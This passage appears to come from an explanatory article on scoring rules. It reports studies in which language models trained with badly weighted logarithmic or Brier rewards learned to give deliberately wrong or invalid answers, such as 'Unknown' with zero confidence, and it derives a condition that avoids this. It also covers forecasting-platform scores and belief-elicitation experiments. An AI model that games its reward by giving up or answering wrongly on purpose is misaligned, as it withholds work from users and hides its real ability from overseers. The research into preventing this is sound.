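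Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often be uncertain. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, after grouping answers by confidence.

| Reward | Correct answers | Brier score (0 to 1) | Calibration error |
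|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Correctness minus logarithmic loss | 59.5% | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The model trained for correctness alone scored 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty every time. The Brier reward corrected this with little loss of accuracy. But a model that always stated a confidence of 62.1% would score about 0.235, so most of the improvement came from lowering overall confidence rather than from distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. On six other sets of questions, the Brier reward reduced the Brier score from 0.46 to 0.21, but the calibration error was still 0.21.

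On HotpotQA, the logarithmic reward did slightly worse than the Brier reward, but it did not lead the model to give deliberately wrong answers. It did in a simpler task that Damani and colleagues designed to provoke this behaviour. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. It was correct 34.4% of the time with the Brier reward, whereas with the logarithmic reward it gave the invalid answer almost every time and was never correct.

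Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found the same behaviour on ordinary questions and derived a condition for avoiding it. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. If the rule is proper, an honest model's expected reward changes at the rate f(c) − g(c) as its chance of being correct rises. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, this difference is smallest at zero confidence. To avoid the behaviour, a correct answer with zero confidence must therefore earn at least as much as a wrong one. If the reward subtracts k times the Brier score, these rewards are 1 − k and 0, so k must not exceed 1.

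They trained three small models with a range of rewards. The table shows the share of correct answers for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA with text removed, easy | HotpotQA with text removed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Minus Brier score | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Minus twice the Brier score | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
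| Minus logarithmic loss | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Minus 0.19 times the logarithmic loss | 31.4% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% |

On HotpotQA, the badly weighted rewards reduced accuracy proportionally more on hard questions than on easy ones, which suggests that the model gave up selectively. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath the model gave up entirely, while on BigMath doubling the weight of the Brier score did almost no harm. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines when a model learns to give up on questions.

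The last row of the table weakens the case for the Brier score in particular. Damani and colleagues pointed out that no fixed weight makes the logarithmic reward safe at every confidence level. But with a weight of 0.19, a model gains by deliberately answering wrongly only when its chance of being correct is below about 1.3%. Limiting stated confidences to between about 0.5% and 99.5% removes that incentive at that weight. The Brier score is easier to use because it is bounded, but the weight matters more than the choice between the two scores.

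Later methods still use the Brier reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on it to train models to reason about a distribution of answers instead of a single one, and *RL-ARC* (2026) combines it with the confidence the model states while reasoning.

### Forecasting platforms and contests

Forecasting platforms use different scores. The *Scoring Rules* page on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the internet forum LessWrong, says that all Metaculus scores are types of logarithmic score, so on a question with several options only the probability given to the option that occurred counts. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses Brier's sum over all the options. When the options have a natural order, such as ranges of a price, it averages the Brier scores for every way of dividing them into "lower" and "higher", which rewards near misses as the ranked probability score does. ForecastBench,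 a benchmark launched in 2024 to compare language models with human forecasters, adopted the Brier score for yes-or-no questions. Because the Brier score hardly separates forecasts of 1% and 0.1%, forecasters on Good Judgment Open and ForecastBench have little reason to work out which is closer to the truth.

Contests can also give forecasters a reason to misreport their probabilities by scoring them against each other. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, which tests forecasts against later earthquakes, has used a "parimutuel gambling score". If a forecaster gives an event probability p_i and the average forecast is p̄, she receives p_i/p̄ − 1 if the event happens and (1 − p_i)/(1 − p̄) − 1 if it does not. Serafini and colleagues prove that this score is improper with three or more forecasters. With many forecasters, each one hardly affects p̄, so her reward is nearly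 linear in her own forecast, and she has the same incentive to exaggerate as under the linear loss. For example, if the others' forecasts are too high, her best forecast is zero.

With only two forecasters, the gambling score is proper and its expected ranking is the same as the Brier score's, but it can mislead an evaluator who scores each forecast separately against a common reference. Serafini and colleagues tested this with 10,000 cells and a reference forecast five times too high. When the forecast of 1 in 1,000 was correct, the results favored the forecast of 1 in 3,000 in 33% of cases and almost never favored the correct one. The Brier and logarithmic scores favored the wrong forecast only 0.05% of the time. Subtracting the other forecasters' average Brier or logarithmic score from each forecaster's own would also give a relative ranking, without changing anyone's incentives.

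### Payment by score

Paying people by a proper score does not guarantee honest forecasts. In early experiments with quadratic payments, people tended to report probabilities too close to 50%, which researchers eventually attributed to risk aversion. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, proposed letting the score determine the chance of winning a fixed prize, so that honesty is best for anyone who wants to maximise that chance, whatever their attitude to risk. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this with an $8 prize on students who had to report a probability they had just been told. If the true probability is 80%, reporting 70% lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, a loss equal to the squared error of 0.1². But if the less likely outcome occurs, it raises the chance of winning from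 36% to 51%, which may appeal to someone who wants to hedge. In an earlier version of the study, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), more than 40% of reports were false when students had full information about the payments, and only 15% of students were consistently truthful. Students who did not see the numerical payments gave fewer false reports, and their reports were not pulled towards 50%. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias in the original data. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a later comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, which suggests that theoretically sound payments do not always produce better data than asking people what they believe without payment.
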